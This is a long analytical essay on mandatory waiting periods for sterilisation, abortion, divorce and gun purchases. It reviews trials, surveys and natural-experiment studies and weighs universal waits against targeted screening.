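If people need to use the time well, helping them think may be more effective than making them wait. Borrero, Mosley and colleagues (2024) tested a website called MyDecision in *A Decision Aid to Support Tubal Sterilization Decision-Making Among Pregnant Women*. The website explains sterilisation through text, audio and video, compares it with other contraceptives, and includes exercises to help patients work out what matters to them. The trial enrolled women in Pittsburgh, Knoxville and San Francisco who were less than 24 weeks pregnant and considering sterilisation after the birth. All had or qualified for Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes.

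The researchers assigned 178 women to use the website in addition to usual care and 178 to usual care alone, and analysed results for 350. Using the site took about 14 minutes in English and 18 in Spanish. Immediately afterwards, women in the website group answered 76.5 percent of ten factual questions correctly, compared with 55.6 percent in the usual-care group. Adjusted for clinic location, the difference was 20.8 percentage points. The website group's average decisional conflict score was 12.7 out of 100, compared with 18.7 in the usual-care group, an adjusted difference of 5.8 points.

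The website greatly improved knowledge of important facts. About 90 percent of the website group knew that a doctor cannot easily reverse the operation, compared with 39 percent of the others. The effect on conflict was modest, partly because the average score of 18.7 was already below 25, the usual cutoff for low conflict. Many of these women therefore misunderstood an essential fact about the operation without feeling very uncertain, and a screen based on the total conflict score would probably have missed them.

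The advantage shrank with time. By the third trimester, about four months later, the website group was 6.7 percentage points ahead on knowledge and 4.1 points lower on conflict. This was partly because the usual-care group had caught up somewhat, after about 86 percent of them had received counselling on contraception. Their average conflict score had fallen by about five points, roughly the website group's initial advantage, but their knowledge had risen by only about six percentage points. Only 54 percent now knew that the operation is hard to reverse. This compares one group over time, and some women had dropped out, so it is weaker evidence than the trial's main result. Still, it suggests that months of waiting can make people feel surer without correcting what they believe.

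The trial compared the website with usual care, and Medicaid's 30-day wait before sterilisation applied to both groups, so it does not show that a website can replace a waiting period. It also didn't follow the women long enough to see who later regretted the operation. Borrero and colleagues suggest testing the site in place of Medicaid's current consent process. A trial that also varied the length of the wait would show whether the delay adds anything once patients understand the operation.

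## What patients report under compulsory waits

Patient surveys capture the real stakes and burdens that laboratory experiments leave out. But researchers don't randomly assign patients to wait, so the answers are good evidence of what happened during a wait but weaker evidence of what it caused.

### Certainty before and after Utah's wait

Between October 2013 and April 2014, Roberts and colleagues recruited 500 women at the four Utah facilities, one of which performed abortions. The women filled in a survey at the start of the information visit that state law required. About three weeks later, interviewers reached 309 of them by telephone.

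The women averaged 15 out of 100 on the Decisional Conflict Scale before the visit. Seventy-one percent had low conflict, and 8 percent (41 women) had high conflict. In the later interview, they described how the visit and the wait had each affected their certainty.

| Reported effect | Information visit | 72-hour wait |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 63% | 74% |
| More certain | 29% | 17% |
| Less certain | 5% | 8% |
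| Both more and less certain | 4% | Not an option |
| Less certain, among women with high conflict | 21% | 33% |
| Less certain, among women with low conflict | 2% | 4% |

At both stages, more women gained certainty than lost it. Women with higher conflict scores at the start were more likely to say that waiting had made them more certain, and also more likely to say that it had made them less certain.

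Roberts and colleagues argue that the visit mattered more than the wait. Women said it reassured them to learn how the procedure worked, meet the staff and see that the facility was safe. Others became less certain when they heard the price, saw the ultrasound or dealt with an employee who read coldly from a script. Of the 14 women whom the visit made less certain, half also lost certainty during the wait, compared with 7 percent of the women whom the visit had not affected. On this reading, the visit unsettles a few women who already had doubts, and their doubts grow as they wait. If so, a clinic could give the same information on the day of the procedure and encourage anyone who is unsure to come back another day. Many clinics already do this, although Roberts and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether a same-day visit would reassure women as much.

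The underlying numbers support that argument less than the percentages do. Of the 24 women who lost certainty during the wait, only seven had lost it at the visit. Fourteen said the visit had made no difference, and three said it had made them more certain. If the women remembered correctly, the wait itself had some effect.

One weakness of the study is its reliance on the women's memories. Interviewers asked about the visit and the wait in the same telephone call, after most of the women had had an abortion, and some may have remembered their feelings as fitting what they later did. Because of a programming error, the questions about the visit also used the word "sure" while the question about the wait used "certain".

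The interviewers reached only about 24 of the 41 highly conflicted patients, so the 33 percent who lost certainty while waiting were about eight people. With a sample this small, chance alone means the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 18 to 53 percent.

More than a third of participants dropped out before the interview. Of the characteristics the researchers compared, those who stayed differed from those who dropped out only in when they had discovered the pregnancy. They were also about as likely to have had an abortion as women across the state. These similarities are reassuring, but the women who dropped out may still have felt differently about the wait. Roberts and colleagues say Mormon women in the study were more likely to lose certainty, and suggest that fewer women would do so in places with fewer Mormons. But their regression results link being Mormon with gaining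 certainty, so the suggestion has no support.

### What the women went on to do

*Utah's 72-Hour Waiting Period for Abortion* (Roberts, Turok and Belusa, 2016), a companion paper from the same survey, reports the outcomes. By the follow-up interview, 267 of the 309 women, or 86 percent, had had an abortion. Another 25 no longer wanted one, eight had miscarried or discovered that they were not pregnant, and seven were still trying to get one. One was undecided, and one had passed her clinic's time limit because of the wait.

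These results allow a rough test of screening. Excluding miscarriages and women still seeking an abortion, 27 women had not had an abortion. Before the visit, 11 of them had said they would prefer to have the baby, nine had preferred an abortion but had at least moderate conflict, and seven had preferred an abortion and had low conflict. Asking each patient which option she preferred would have flagged about 5 percent of all patients, including 11 of these 27. Also flagging everyone with a conflict score of 25 or more would have identified 20 of the 27, a sensitivity of 74 percent, but would have flagged about 30 percent of all patients.

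A screen does worse at finding women who will lose certainty while they wait. The usual cutoff for high conflict would have identified only about eight of the 24 who did.

It is harder to say how many of the 27 changed course because of the wait. One woman, who had always opposed abortion, cancelled her appointment about two days after the information visit. She might have had the abortion if the clinic had offered it on the day of that visit. Others might have changed their minds without a wait. In earlier studies of clinics with no wait or a two-hour one, 2 to 7 percent of women who came for an abortion did not have one, for any reason. In Utah, 14 percent did not. The difference is weak evidence that the wait mattered, because the Utah women were attending an information visit and some came only to explore their options.

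A comparison over time avoids some of this problem. Utah required a 24-hour wait before its rule changed in 2012. According to George Washington University's *New in Women's Health Issues*, Jessica Sanders and colleagues found that the share of women who returned after counselling fell slightly between the last year of the old rule and the first year of the new one.

### What the wait cost them

The information visit cost women an average of $44 in travel, lost wages, childcare and similar expenses, according to Roberts and colleagues. That is 11 percent of the average $387 that patients paid for the abortion itself. Their household income averaged about $22,000 a year. To arrange the visit, six percent of the women had to tell someone, such as an employer or a relative, that they were seeking an abortion.

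The law required a 72-hour wait, but women waited eight days on average. Among those who waited longer than required, 48 percent said the clinic had no earlier appointment and 6 percent said they had wanted more time.

When the interviewers asked women about the hardest part of waiting, 22 percent said they wanted the abortion to be over, 11 percent mentioned the advancing pregnancy, and 8 percent said they had questioned the decision. The hardest parts of making two visits were mostly practical, especially missing work and travelling a long way. A state could keep the wait and remove much of this burden by letting patients receive the information by telephone or video.

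Waits also harm some patients much more than the average patient. *Spatial dimensions of telemedicine and abortion access*, an interview study, describes a Utah patient who was pregnant after a rape and relived it with each symptom. She learned that the wait and a shortage of appointments would delay her by a couple of weeks, and found a clinic in Nevada that could see her within 48 hours.

In the model from the theory section, if screening a patient is a tenth as burdensome as delaying her, a universal wait beats the broader screen, which catches 20 of the 27, only if the average benefit of delay to those 27 women is more than about 26 times its burden. If the $44 were the whole burden, the average benefit would have to exceed roughly $1,200, or about $12,000 for each woman helped if the wait helped only one in ten of the 27. Many people would pay more than $1,200 to avoid a mistaken decision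 about a pregnancy, so the case against Utah's law cannot rest on travel expenses alone. It depends on how much weight one gives the distress and the later abortions, and on how many women the wait helped.

### A comparison across states

The Utah survey had no comparison group. *Abortion Waiting Periods and Decision Certainty among People Searching Online* (Jovel, Cartwright and colleagues, 2021) compared people in states with and without waiting laws. The researchers recruited pregnant people searching online for abortion care through search advertisements, and surveyed them again four weeks later. The analysis covered 750 people from across the United States, 396 of whom had had an abortion by then.

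Patients' certainty did not rise significantly in states with waiting laws. Their average conflict score fell by only 1.0 point on the 100-point scale, where a lower score means greater certainty. The published confidence interval, −2.8 to 2.8, is not centred on that estimate, so one of the numbers may be a misprint. Even a fall of 2.8 points would be a small gain in certainty.

An average can be near zero even when individuals change in opposite directions, as Utah's conflicted women reported doing. Some participants in states with waiting laws may never have reached a clinic, and so may not have gone through the wait. The researchers also did not assign people to states, although they adjusted for other differences between them.

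People who were still seeking an abortion after four weeks had become less certain. Their average score rose from 28.8 to 32.2, where higher scores mean less certainty. Obstacles may have made them less certain, or they may have taken longer because they had doubts. ANSIRH, the researchers' institute, acknowledges that the study did not measure the harms of waiting.

### Ireland's disputed figures

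Irish law allows abortion on request up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, but a woman must wait three days between asking a doctor for an abortion and having one. The Irish Family Planning Association (IFPA), which provides abortions and opposes the wait, has published figures on its own clients. The Irish Times' *Over 95 per cent of women who sought abortions* (2023) reports that 459 women who came to the IFPA's two Dublin clinics in 2021 were eligible for early abortion care. Twelve did not get back in touch, and 97.5 percent of the other 447 had an abortion. Even if all 12 continued their pregnancies, about 95 percent of the 459 women had an abortion.

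The association now puts the figure at 98 percent. *Abortion is the only healthcare service on which the law imposes a waiting period*, a letter from IFPA to a newspaper, bases this on 2,390 clients who had a first consultation between 2021 and 2024. The letter adds that 4.1 percent of them no longer needed an abortion because of a miscarriage or a similar reason. The two shares add up to more than 100 percent, so the 98 percent must exclude these women.

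Defenders of the wait cite national totals instead. Government figures in Crux's *Irish parliament defeats bill seeking to remove abortion waiting period* (2026) show that 10,779 women had a first consultation in 2022 and doctors carried out 8,156 abortions, a difference of 2,623, or 24 percent. Between 2019 and 2024, first appointments exceeded second appointments by more than 10,000. The Irish Times' *Fine Gael TD compares three-day abortion wait to duration of hangover* (2026) reports that Peter Roche, a member of parliament, called it "fair to assume" that thousands of children are alive as a result.

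Women who do not return for an abortion after a first appointment may not have changed their minds. Cliona Murphy, a senior doctor at Ireland's public health service, the Health Service Executive, told a parliamentary committee that many of them may have gone to another doctor, moved to hospital care or miscarried. The Irish Times' *Three-day abortion wait hits women in ‘straitened circumstances’ hardest, HSE says* (2026) also reports her citing IFPA research in which 1.8 percent of women chose to continue the pregnancy after the first appointment. Even ZENIT's *Ireland’s Abortion Debate Reignites as Parliament Moves to End Three-Day Waiting Period* (2026), which is sympathetic to the wait, accepts that not all of the women who did not return had changed their minds.

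If 1.8 percent of the women who had a first consultation in 2022 continued their pregnancies, that would be about 190. Miscarriages at the IFPA's rate would account for about 440 more of the gap. But the association's clients may not be typical. Gript, an outlet critical of its claim, puts the number of clients in its 2024 analysis at 677, equal to about 6 percent of Ireland's abortions that year. Women who choose a specialist clinic in Dublin may be surer of their decision than women who first ask their family doctor. The number who changed their minds in 2022 was therefore probably above 190 and well below 2,623. Tracking each woman from her first consultation to the outcome would narrow the range, but would not show how many would have changed their minds without a wait.

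For *Abortion policy implementation in Ireland* (2022), Mishtal, Reeves and colleagues interviewed 20 Irish general practitioners who provide abortions. All but one wanted the compulsory wait abolished or made optional, yet several said it could help some patients. One called it "actually a good thing" except for women close to the 12-week limit, for whom it could be a disaster. The sample left out doctors who don't provide abortions, who may view the wait more favourably.

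An official review by the barrister Marie O'Shea found in 2023 that the wait was pushing some women past the legal limit. It recommended making the wait optional, The Journal reports. In Favier and Mulroy's *Should the mandatory three-day wait for abortion be lifted?*, Eilís Mulroy, who heads the Pro Life Campaign, objects that O'Shea interviewed none of the women who had changed their minds. This criticism is fair because these women could best say whether the wait had helped them.

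On 17 June 2026, the lower house of the Irish parliament voted 86 to 70 to advance a bill abolishing the three-day abortion wait. The Health Service Executive has since told the health committee that the wait has no clinical justification, and that time to reflect should be available to women who want it but not compulsory. The Irish Times' *Oireachtas committee to hear no clinical reason for retaining three-day abortion wait* (2026) notes that officials rarely take a position on such a policy. The committee was still hearing evidence on 30 September, and the wait remained in force.

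### The case for keeping a universal wait

Defenders can point out that many conflicted women changed course. Roberts and colleagues report outcomes for 22 of the highly conflicted women in Utah, ten of whom were still pregnant three weeks later. The law gave these women time without requiring them to admit doubt to a stranger. Mulroy describes a woman who spent the wait discussing childcare and other support with a friend and then kept the baby.

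The usual reply is that a clinic could have identified most of these women in advance and offered them time to decide. Some had already said they preferred to have the baby. But an offer works only if the patient accepts it, and nobody has tested how many conflicted women would.

Clinics may also screen poorly. In the Irish interviews, one person involved in the policy said that general practitioners are "extremely good at spotting people who are undecided", but the study did not test this. Judging by the Utah data, even a well-established questionnaire would have missed seven of the 27 women described earlier. Roberts and colleagues reply that about 2 percent of women in their survey had low conflict and then stopped seeking an abortion, similar to the share in places with no wait or a short one. If so, a universal wait does little for the women a screen would miss.

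Some clinics already screen patients for uncertainty. According to *Dimensions of decision difficulty in women's decision-making about abortion*, Dutch clinics routinely check that a woman is certain and do not perform the abortion while she hesitates. *Evaluating the impact of a mandatory pre-abortion ultrasound viewing law* describes a US clinic where counsellors recorded each patient as firm or uncertain. Counsellors talked longer with uncertain patients and sent some elsewhere for more counselling before booking an abortion.

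*Three-day abortion wait avoids coercive pressure on women to have termination* (Griffin, 2026) reports that doctors who support the Irish wait told the committee it protects women from being coerced into an abortion. The Utah papers did not test this, but they give reasons to think that a wait can also increase pressure. Nine percent of the women reported violence from the man involved in the pregnancy, and two visits are harder to hide from such a man than one. Ireland's National Women's Council makes a similar point about domestic abuse in GCN's *Dáil votes to end three-day abortion waiting period*. Women can also be pressured not to have an abortion. Of the 34 Utah women who were still pregnant at follow-up, 13 said one reason was that people in their lives did not want them to have one. A private conversation with trained staff seems more likely to uncover coercion than a three-day wait.

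### Whether certainty is the right measure

These surveys mostly assess a wait by its effect on certainty, but it is unclear which effect would count as success. A woman who becomes less certain may avoid a mistake by deciding to have the baby, or she may have the abortion anyway and find it harder to live with. Utah women with a history of depression were more likely than others to say that waiting had made them less certain, but those with a history of depression or anxiety were no less likely to have the abortion. For some of them, the wait may have added distress without changing the decision, though the estimates for this group are very imprecise.

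Increased certainty is just as ambiguous. It may come from careful thought or from a wish to stop thinking about a painful choice. In the sterilisation trial described earlier, women in the usual-care group felt surer after several months, but many still did not know that the operation is hard to reverse.

A certainty score also measures only how sure someone is at one moment. *Should prenatal care providers offer pregnancy options counseling?* used the same scale with women at their first prenatal visit. They averaged 10.3, and only 3 percent had high conflict, yet 31 percent had considered an abortion during the pregnancy. *Dimensions of decision difficulty* cites studies in which 25 to 35 percent of abortion patients had found the decision at least somewhat difficult. People can struggle with a choice and be sure of it by the time they reach a clinic, so a low conflict score on arrival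 does not mean they decided hastily or without doubt.

Many defenders of the wait measure its success differently. Mulroy sees its main benefit as the pregnancies that women continue, and a finding that most patients were certain doesn't count against that benefit. People who want patients to make the choice that suits them best need other evidence, such as whether women later regret the decision and whether it fitted their values. The Utah and online surveys followed women for only three or four weeks, too short a time to answer either question.

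## Changes in law: abortion and divorce

Surveys of abortion patients miss women who never reached a clinic. When one state introduces a waiting period and similar states do not, researchers can help fill this gap by comparing abortions and births among all women living in those states, including those who gave up on getting an abortion.

### How a law becomes a natural experiment

To estimate the effect of a new waiting period, we need to compare the change in a state's abortion rate with the change in similar states that didn't introduce one, because abortion rates also change for other reasons. If the rate falls by 15 percent in the state with the new law and by 5 percent in the others, the estimated effect of the law is the difference, a fall of about 10 percent. This assumes that without the law all the states would have followed the same trend. Nobody can test that directly, but it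 is easier to believe if their rates moved in parallel before the law.

*The Impact of State Mandatory Counseling and Waiting Period Laws on Abortion* (Joyce, Henshaw and colleagues, 2009), a review of 12 studies, describes a further problem with abortion data. National figures often count abortions where they take place, not where the patient lives. If women cross a state border to avoid a wait, their home state's count falls even though they still had abortions. Good studies therefore count by residence and try to include abortions in other states.

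### Mississippi and Tennessee

From August 1992, women in Mississippi had to receive state-required information in person and then wait 24 hours before an abortion, so most needed two visits. *The Impact of Mississippi's Mandatory Delay Law on Abortions and Births* (Joyce 1997) compared Mississippi with Georgia and South Carolina, which had no such law. Over the next 12 months, the abortion rate among residents fell 12 percent more in Mississippi than in South Carolina and 14 percent more than in Georgia. The share of abortions after 12 weeks of pregnancy rose 39 percent more in Mississippi than in either of the other states. The share performed out of state rose 42 percent more than in South Carolina.

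Both comparison states began enforcing parental notification laws during the study. If those laws reduced abortions among teenagers, they would have made Mississippi's relative fall look smaller than it was.

The law apparently led some women to have later abortions and others to have none. The share of abortions that were late rose by 39 percent, while the total number fell by 12 to 14 percent. That fall could have raised the share by only about 15 percent, even if all the abortions that didn't happen would have been early ones. The larger rise implies that the number of late abortions grew by about a fifth.

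Mississippi's neighbours had no waits in 1992, so women near a border could avoid the law by travelling. In May 2015, Tennessee introduced a 48-hour wait after in-person counselling. All its neighbours already had waits, so avoiding the law by travelling was much harder. *New Evidence on the Effects of Mandatory Waiting Periods for Abortion* (Lindo and Pineda-Torres, 2019) compared Tennessee with 26 other states up to 2016, and with 12 up to 2017.

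The share of abortions performed in the second trimester rose from 6.6 percent in 2010–2014 to 9.8 percent in 2015–2017, while it fell slightly in the comparison states. Lindo and Pineda-Torres estimate that the law raised the share by 3.2 to 4.9 percentage points, or roughly a half to three-quarters. To check whether chance could explain the increase, they repeated the analysis as if each of the other states in turn had introduced the law, and none showed as large a rise.

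The effect on the total number of abortions is less certain. In the fullest model, the rate fell by 12 to 14 percent, but nearly one in five of the other states had a change at least that large without any new law. The counts also missed some Tennessee women who went to other states. Georgia, the most common destination, reported its Tennessee patients only in 2014 and 2016, and the estimated fall in 2016 was 6 to 11 percent.

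Lindo and Pineda-Torres also estimated what the law could cost a patient. The second appointment added $25 to $70 in fees, and travel and lost wages or childcare could bring the total to $256. If the delay meant she needed a more expensive procedure or had to go to a more distant clinic, the total could reach $929. Both totals are upper estimates based on clinic prices and travel times. They are far above the $44 average that Utah patients reported for their information visit, but that survey left out women who never arrived. Lindo had been an expert witness in litigation over the Tennessee law before the research began.

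### A wait with one visit or two

By 2018, 26 states enforced waiting periods for abortion. Fifteen allowed women to receive the required information remotely, such as by telephone, and make a single trip to the clinic. The other 11 required two trips. In *Cooling off or Burdened?*, Myers (2021) used changes in state law since 1992 to estimate the effects of one-trip and two-trip waiting periods, adjusting for national trends, lasting differences between states, and changes in their populations, economies and other policies.

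| Outcome | Wait with one visit | Wait with two visits |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion rate among residents | +0.7% | −8.9% |
| Share of abortions in the first 8 weeks | −1.6% | −8.1% |
| Share of abortions in the second trimester | −1.4% | +19.1% |
| Birth rate | +0.5% | +1.5% |

The fall in abortions under two-visit laws is the most reliable of these results. It stays between about 9 and 14 percent no matter which of the adjustments Myers leaves out, but shrinks to 5.5 percent with a different set of abortion counts that covers fewer years.

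The 19 percent rise in second-trimester abortions is less certain. Without the adjustments for population, economy and other policies, the estimate is a fall of about 1 percent. This result therefore depends on the choice of adjustments, although Myers describes her main results as substantially unchanged by it. The rises in Mississippi and Tennessee suggest that second-trimester abortions did increase, but the size of the increase is uncertain. Every version of the analysis shows a smaller delay, from the first eight weeks to weeks nine to twelve.

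The effect on births is also uncertain. There were nearly five births for every abortion, so if every missing abortion had led to a birth, the birth rate would have risen by about 1.9 percent. Myers's estimate of a 1.5 percent rise implies that about three-quarters did. But when she used only the states and years with complete abortion figures, the rise was 0.7 percent, which implies little more than a third. Some of the other women may have avoided becoming pregnant, miscarried, or had unrecorded abortions.

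The one-visit laws are the best test of delay itself. They give women information and usually 24 hours to consider it, without making them travel twice. If that time changed many minds, abortions should have fallen under these laws as well. In a version of Myers's model with wider margins of error, the effect of a one-visit wait lies between a fall of about 3 percent and a rise of about 4 percent, while a two-visit wait reduces abortions by about 10 percent.

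A 24-hour wait alone might therefore lead a few women in every hundred to continue a pregnancy. That would fit the Utah survey, in which only a small minority arrived with serious doubts. But it would explain at most about a third of the decline under two-visit laws. Joyce and colleagues reached a similar view in 2009, finding that one-visit laws postponed some abortions but had no other measurable effect on reproductive outcomes.

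Longer waits could have a different effect. Alabama, North Carolina and Oklahoma extended their one-visit waits to 48 or 72 hours in 2014 and 2015, and Myers estimates that waits of this kind reduced abortions by 5.6 percent. This is the best sign in her data that time alone may matter. But the estimate covers three states and a few years, and she considers the corresponding estimate for births implausibly large. A longer wait can also create practical obstacles, for example if a clinic performs abortions on only one or two days a week.

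All these estimates describe American law before 2022, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. Mississippi and Tennessee have since banned almost all abortions.

### Changed minds or blocked decisions

A fall in abortions may mean that women reconsidered, or that they still wanted an abortion and could not get one. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who defends a waiting period as a help to the woman deciding. The Supreme Court had almost no data on which explanation was right when it upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour wait in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* in 1992. Chief Justice Rehnquist and three other justices nevertheless endorsed an earlier description of such a wait as "surely a small cost to impose".

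Myers compared how much births rose at different distances from a clinic. A day to reflect should be about as useful to women who live near a clinic as to those who live far away, but a second trip is much harder for those who live far away. Among women under 30, two-visit laws raised births by 2.3 percent in the quarter of counties closest to a clinic and by 7.8 percent in the most distant quarter.

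She made a similar comparison by income. People generally have more children in good economic times, so women who reconsider should be more likely to continue a pregnancy where the economy is strong. If the obstacle is money, births should rise most where people are poor. Births rose by 1.6 percent in the least poor counties and 4.5 percent in the poorest.

This is good evidence that the second visit blocks some women, but it does not rule out changes of mind. Women in remote counties may be more religious or have more doubts about abortion. In-person counselling may also persuade some women whom a telephone call would not, and births rose even in the counties nearest clinics. Still, to explain the whole pattern, persuasion would have to be more than three times as effective in the most distant counties. The evidence from income is weaker, because Myers found no clear link with economic conditions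 among women aged 30 to 44.

Myers also cites a survey of Arizona patients taken just before the state began requiring two visits. Nine percent expected that the rule would have prevented their abortion, and 31 percent that it would have delayed it. The first figure is close to her estimate of the fall in abortions, though the patients were guessing about a law they had not experienced.

If changes of mind account for at most a third of the fall, a two-visit law blocks at least two women for each one who reconsiders. Judged only by its effects on the women themselves, the law would have to help each woman who reconsiders more than twice as much as it harms each one it blocks, and also make up for the later abortions and the extra expense. This calculation is rough, since it assumes that one-visit and two-visit laws give women equally good chances to reflect. But it strengthens the case for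 letting patients receive the information remotely.

### The wider research

de Londras, Cleeve and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of mandatory waiting periods on abortion-related outcomes*, reviewed 34 studies for the World Health Organization's guideline on abortion care, which recommends against compulsory waits. The studies fairly consistently linked waits with later abortions and higher costs, especially when the law required two visits. The burden was heavier for women who were poor, lived far from a clinic, or were Black or Hispanic.

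Six studies in the review suggest that waits may lead women to continue pregnancies, and seven found no general change in abortions, unintended pregnancies or births. Comparing these counts is misleading because at least four of the seven are by the same author, Medoff, and are unlikely to be fully independent. Some studies also looked at waits that required no second visit, or at packages of several abortion laws, so they could not isolate the effect of a two-visit wait.

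The review did not grade the quality of individual studies, on the grounds that the standard tools are unsuitable for work that also applies human rights law. It wrongly lists Myers's study as partly a randomised trial. All 34 studies come from the United States, although most countries with national waits are in Europe. The review is therefore useful for identifying the kinds of harm that researchers have reported, but it is a poor guide to the size of the effects.

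de Londras and colleagues also address regret, which surveys lasting three or four weeks could not measure. They cite American research in which relief was the most common emotion five years after an abortion, and they describe regret as very rare. If so, there are few mistaken abortions for a wait to prevent. But these findings concern women who had abortions, some of them after a compulsory wait, and cannot show how the women who changed their minds would have felt.

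### Divorce by agreement

Divorce raises the same problem of interpretation, and it is more complicated because two people have to act. Since January 2021, a Chinese couple who agree to divorce have had to wait 30 days after applying to the civil affairs office. Either spouse may withdraw the application during that time. Both must then return in person within another 30 days to collect the divorce certificate, or the application lapses.

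The 30-day wait does not apply when one spouse sues for divorce in court. It therefore delays the couples with the least open dispute, who have already agreed to divorce and settled the terms. Contested cases have other delays, since the judge must first attempt mediation. If the purpose of the wait is to catch doubtful decisions, this group is a strange choice unless couples who agree quickly are more likely to be acting rashly.

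Like Mississippi's abortion law, the Chinese rule combines a wait with a second visit. A fall in registered divorces could mean that couples reconciled, postponed the divorce, or went to court instead, or that one spouse failed to return.

Some of these explanations would affect the statistics differently. If the rule only delayed every divorce by a month, divorces would fall by about a twelfth in the first year and not at all in later years. Couples who hurried to divorce before the rule began would make the first-year fall look larger. A move to the courts should raise the number of court divorces. Reconciliation is harder to detect, because a couple who let an application lapse may apply again or live apart without divorcing. Researchers would have to follow couples for several years to know whether they had reconciled.

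The right to withdraw is especially dangerous in cases of domestic violence. An abusive husband may agree to a divorce and then change his mind within the 30 days, leaving his wife married to him while she seeks his agreement again or goes to court. He can also block the divorce by failing to appear at the second visit.

South Korea has a similar wait but allows exceptions. Since 2008, couples divorcing by agreement have had to wait three months if they have children to raise and one month otherwise. A family court can shorten or waive the wait in urgent cases, such as when violence would cause one spouse unbearable suffering. The exception protects only victims who tell the court about the violence and persuade it to act.

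## Gun purchases: a wait for all buyers compared with orders against some

Some US states make almost every gun buyer wait before taking the gun home. Many states, including several with waits, let a judge order guns taken from a person who seems dangerous. Gun laws therefore allow a fairly direct comparison of the two designs, and some of the best evidence for universal waits comes from them.

*Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* reports that six states and the District of Columbia had waiting periods for every type of gun in January 2024. Another four states had them for certain types, such as handguns. The waits ranged from 3 to 14 days.

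### Why a wait can work without a screen

Hadah, Compta and Saffouri (2026) write in *The Effects of Waiting Periods on Firearm Suicides in the U.S.* that many suicide attempts follow short-lived hopelessness or distress. Attempts with a gun are usually fatal, so the person rarely gets a chance to reconsider. A few days without a gun may be enough for the crisis to pass.

It is hard to tell which buyers are in danger. A dealer sees a customer for a few minutes, and a customer in crisis has good reason to hide it. The background check searches for criminal convictions and other legal bars to owning a gun, but many people in their first crisis have a clean record. A universal wait is the better policy under the earlier model because dangerous purchases, though rare, cause enormous harm, and a screen at the counter would miss most of them.

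A wait does much less for people who already own a gun. The Western Journal's *NRA Scores Huge Second Amendment Victory After State AG Agrees to Settle* (2026) reports that Florida's three-day wait exempted people with concealed-carry permits and people trading in another handgun. Most of them presumably had a gun at home, so exempting them probably made the law less burdensome without causing many more deaths.

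### How many lives waits save

The best-known estimates come from *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017), which used changes in state law between 1970 and 2014 to compare gun deaths in states with and without waits. It estimates that a wait reduces gun homicides by about 17 percent. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* cites a 7 to 11 percent fall in gun suicides, or 22 to 35 fewer deaths a year in an average state. MinnPost's *Study finds that waiting periods for gun purchases save lives* (2017) reports that existing waits prevented about 750 homicides a year nationwide, and that extending them to every state would prevent another 910.

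States choose when to change their laws, perhaps in response to rising violence, which could bias the comparison. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the Brady Act, a federal law that imposed a temporary wait on some states in 1994. Congress set the timing for all of these states at once, so local trends are less likely to explain the results. Gun homicides again fell by about 17 percent and gun suicides by about 6 percent, according to *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017).

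The homicide estimate implies that making buyers wait a few days would prevent about one in six gun killings. That is surprisingly large, because many killers already have a gun or get one without going to a dealer. Another study, reported by Medical Xpress (2018), found no consistent evidence of fewer homicides.

*The Science of Gun Policy* (Morral, Ramchand and colleagues, 2018) was the first edition of a review in which RAND, a research institute, grades the evidence on American gun laws. According to Giving Compass's summary, a later edition found "moderate evidence" that waiting periods reduce both gun suicides and total homicides, but the evidence on suicide is more consistent across studies and fits better with the idea of a brief crisis.

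Most estimates of the fall in gun suicides are between 2 and 12 percent. Hadah and colleagues cite Edwards and colleagues (2018), who estimated a fall of 2 to 7 percent. Arnold and Priestley (2025) found a fall of about 5 percent in gun suicides and 2 percent in all suicides, according to ICPSR's *Mandatory gun purchase waiting periods lower suicide rates*. People who can't get a gun might use another method, so the fall in all suicides matters too. Guns account for a little over half of American suicides, so a 5 percent fall in gun suicides would reduce the total by about 2.5 percent if nobody switched methods. The 2 percent fall suggests that most of the people whom the waits stopped from using a gun did not switch.

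Arnold and Priestley also found that waiting periods had the largest effect in counties at least 50 miles from a state without one. Buyers seem to avoid the wait by crossing state lines, much as abortion patients in Mississippi did.

The highest recent estimate, by Hadah and colleagues, needs more caution. They analysed county death records from 1959 to 2019 and found that waits reduced gun suicides by 12 percent, or 0.92 deaths per 100,000 people. They say that waits prevent about 3,000 deaths a year, but this figure is better read as the effect of a national wait compared with none at all. A reduction of 0.92 per 100,000 comes to about 3,000 deaths only across the whole US population, and most states have no wait.

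Their results for separate groups are inconsistent with their overall result. They report that waits reduced gun suicides among white people by 14.4 per 100,000, or 37 percent, which implies a starting rate of about 39. Their overall result implies a starting rate of about 7.7 for everyone. Both cannot be right, because white people were a large majority of the population for most of the period. The overall estimate is closer to those of other researchers, but an error in the group results may well affect it too.

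### Separating the wait from the background check

The Brady Act introduced background checks together with its wait, so a fall in deaths after 1994 could be due to either. Repeals of state waiting periods are a better test of the delay alone, because federal law has required licensed dealers everywhere since 1998 to run a check that usually takes minutes, and that check stays in place when a state drops its wait. Hadah and colleagues cite Oliphant (2022), who found that suicides rose after Wisconsin repealed its handgun wait. This is evidence that the delay itself reduces suicides, though it comes from only one state.

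Hadah and colleagues studied repeals of gun waiting periods in several states and found that gun suicides rose by 4.5 percent and suicides by other methods by 12.6 percent. It is hard to see how a repeal could increase suicides by other methods, so something else was probably raising suicide rates in those states.

They also report that each extra day of waiting is associated with fewer gun suicides, which would suggest that the delay itself causes the reduction. But *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries* describes waits of two to seven days as the most effective. The evidence for a wait of several days is stronger than the evidence for any specific length.

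### Orders against particular people

An extreme risk protection order, often called a red-flag order, lets a court temporarily take guns from a named person and bar that person from buying more. Usually a relative or the police must ask for it. In most states a judge can issue a short order at once and a longer one, often for up to a year, after a hearing for the gun owner. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia had such laws in January 2024.

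The mass shooting in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023 shows why such orders are attractive and how they can fail if the authorities identify someone as dangerous but do not take his guns. The gunman had bought the weapon more than three months earlier, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Amendment Roundup* (2026) points out, so the 72-hour wait that Maine enacted after the attack would not have stopped him. The police had known since May that his mental health was declining, and he had threatened to shoot up an army base. An independent commission later criticised both the police and the military for not disarming him.

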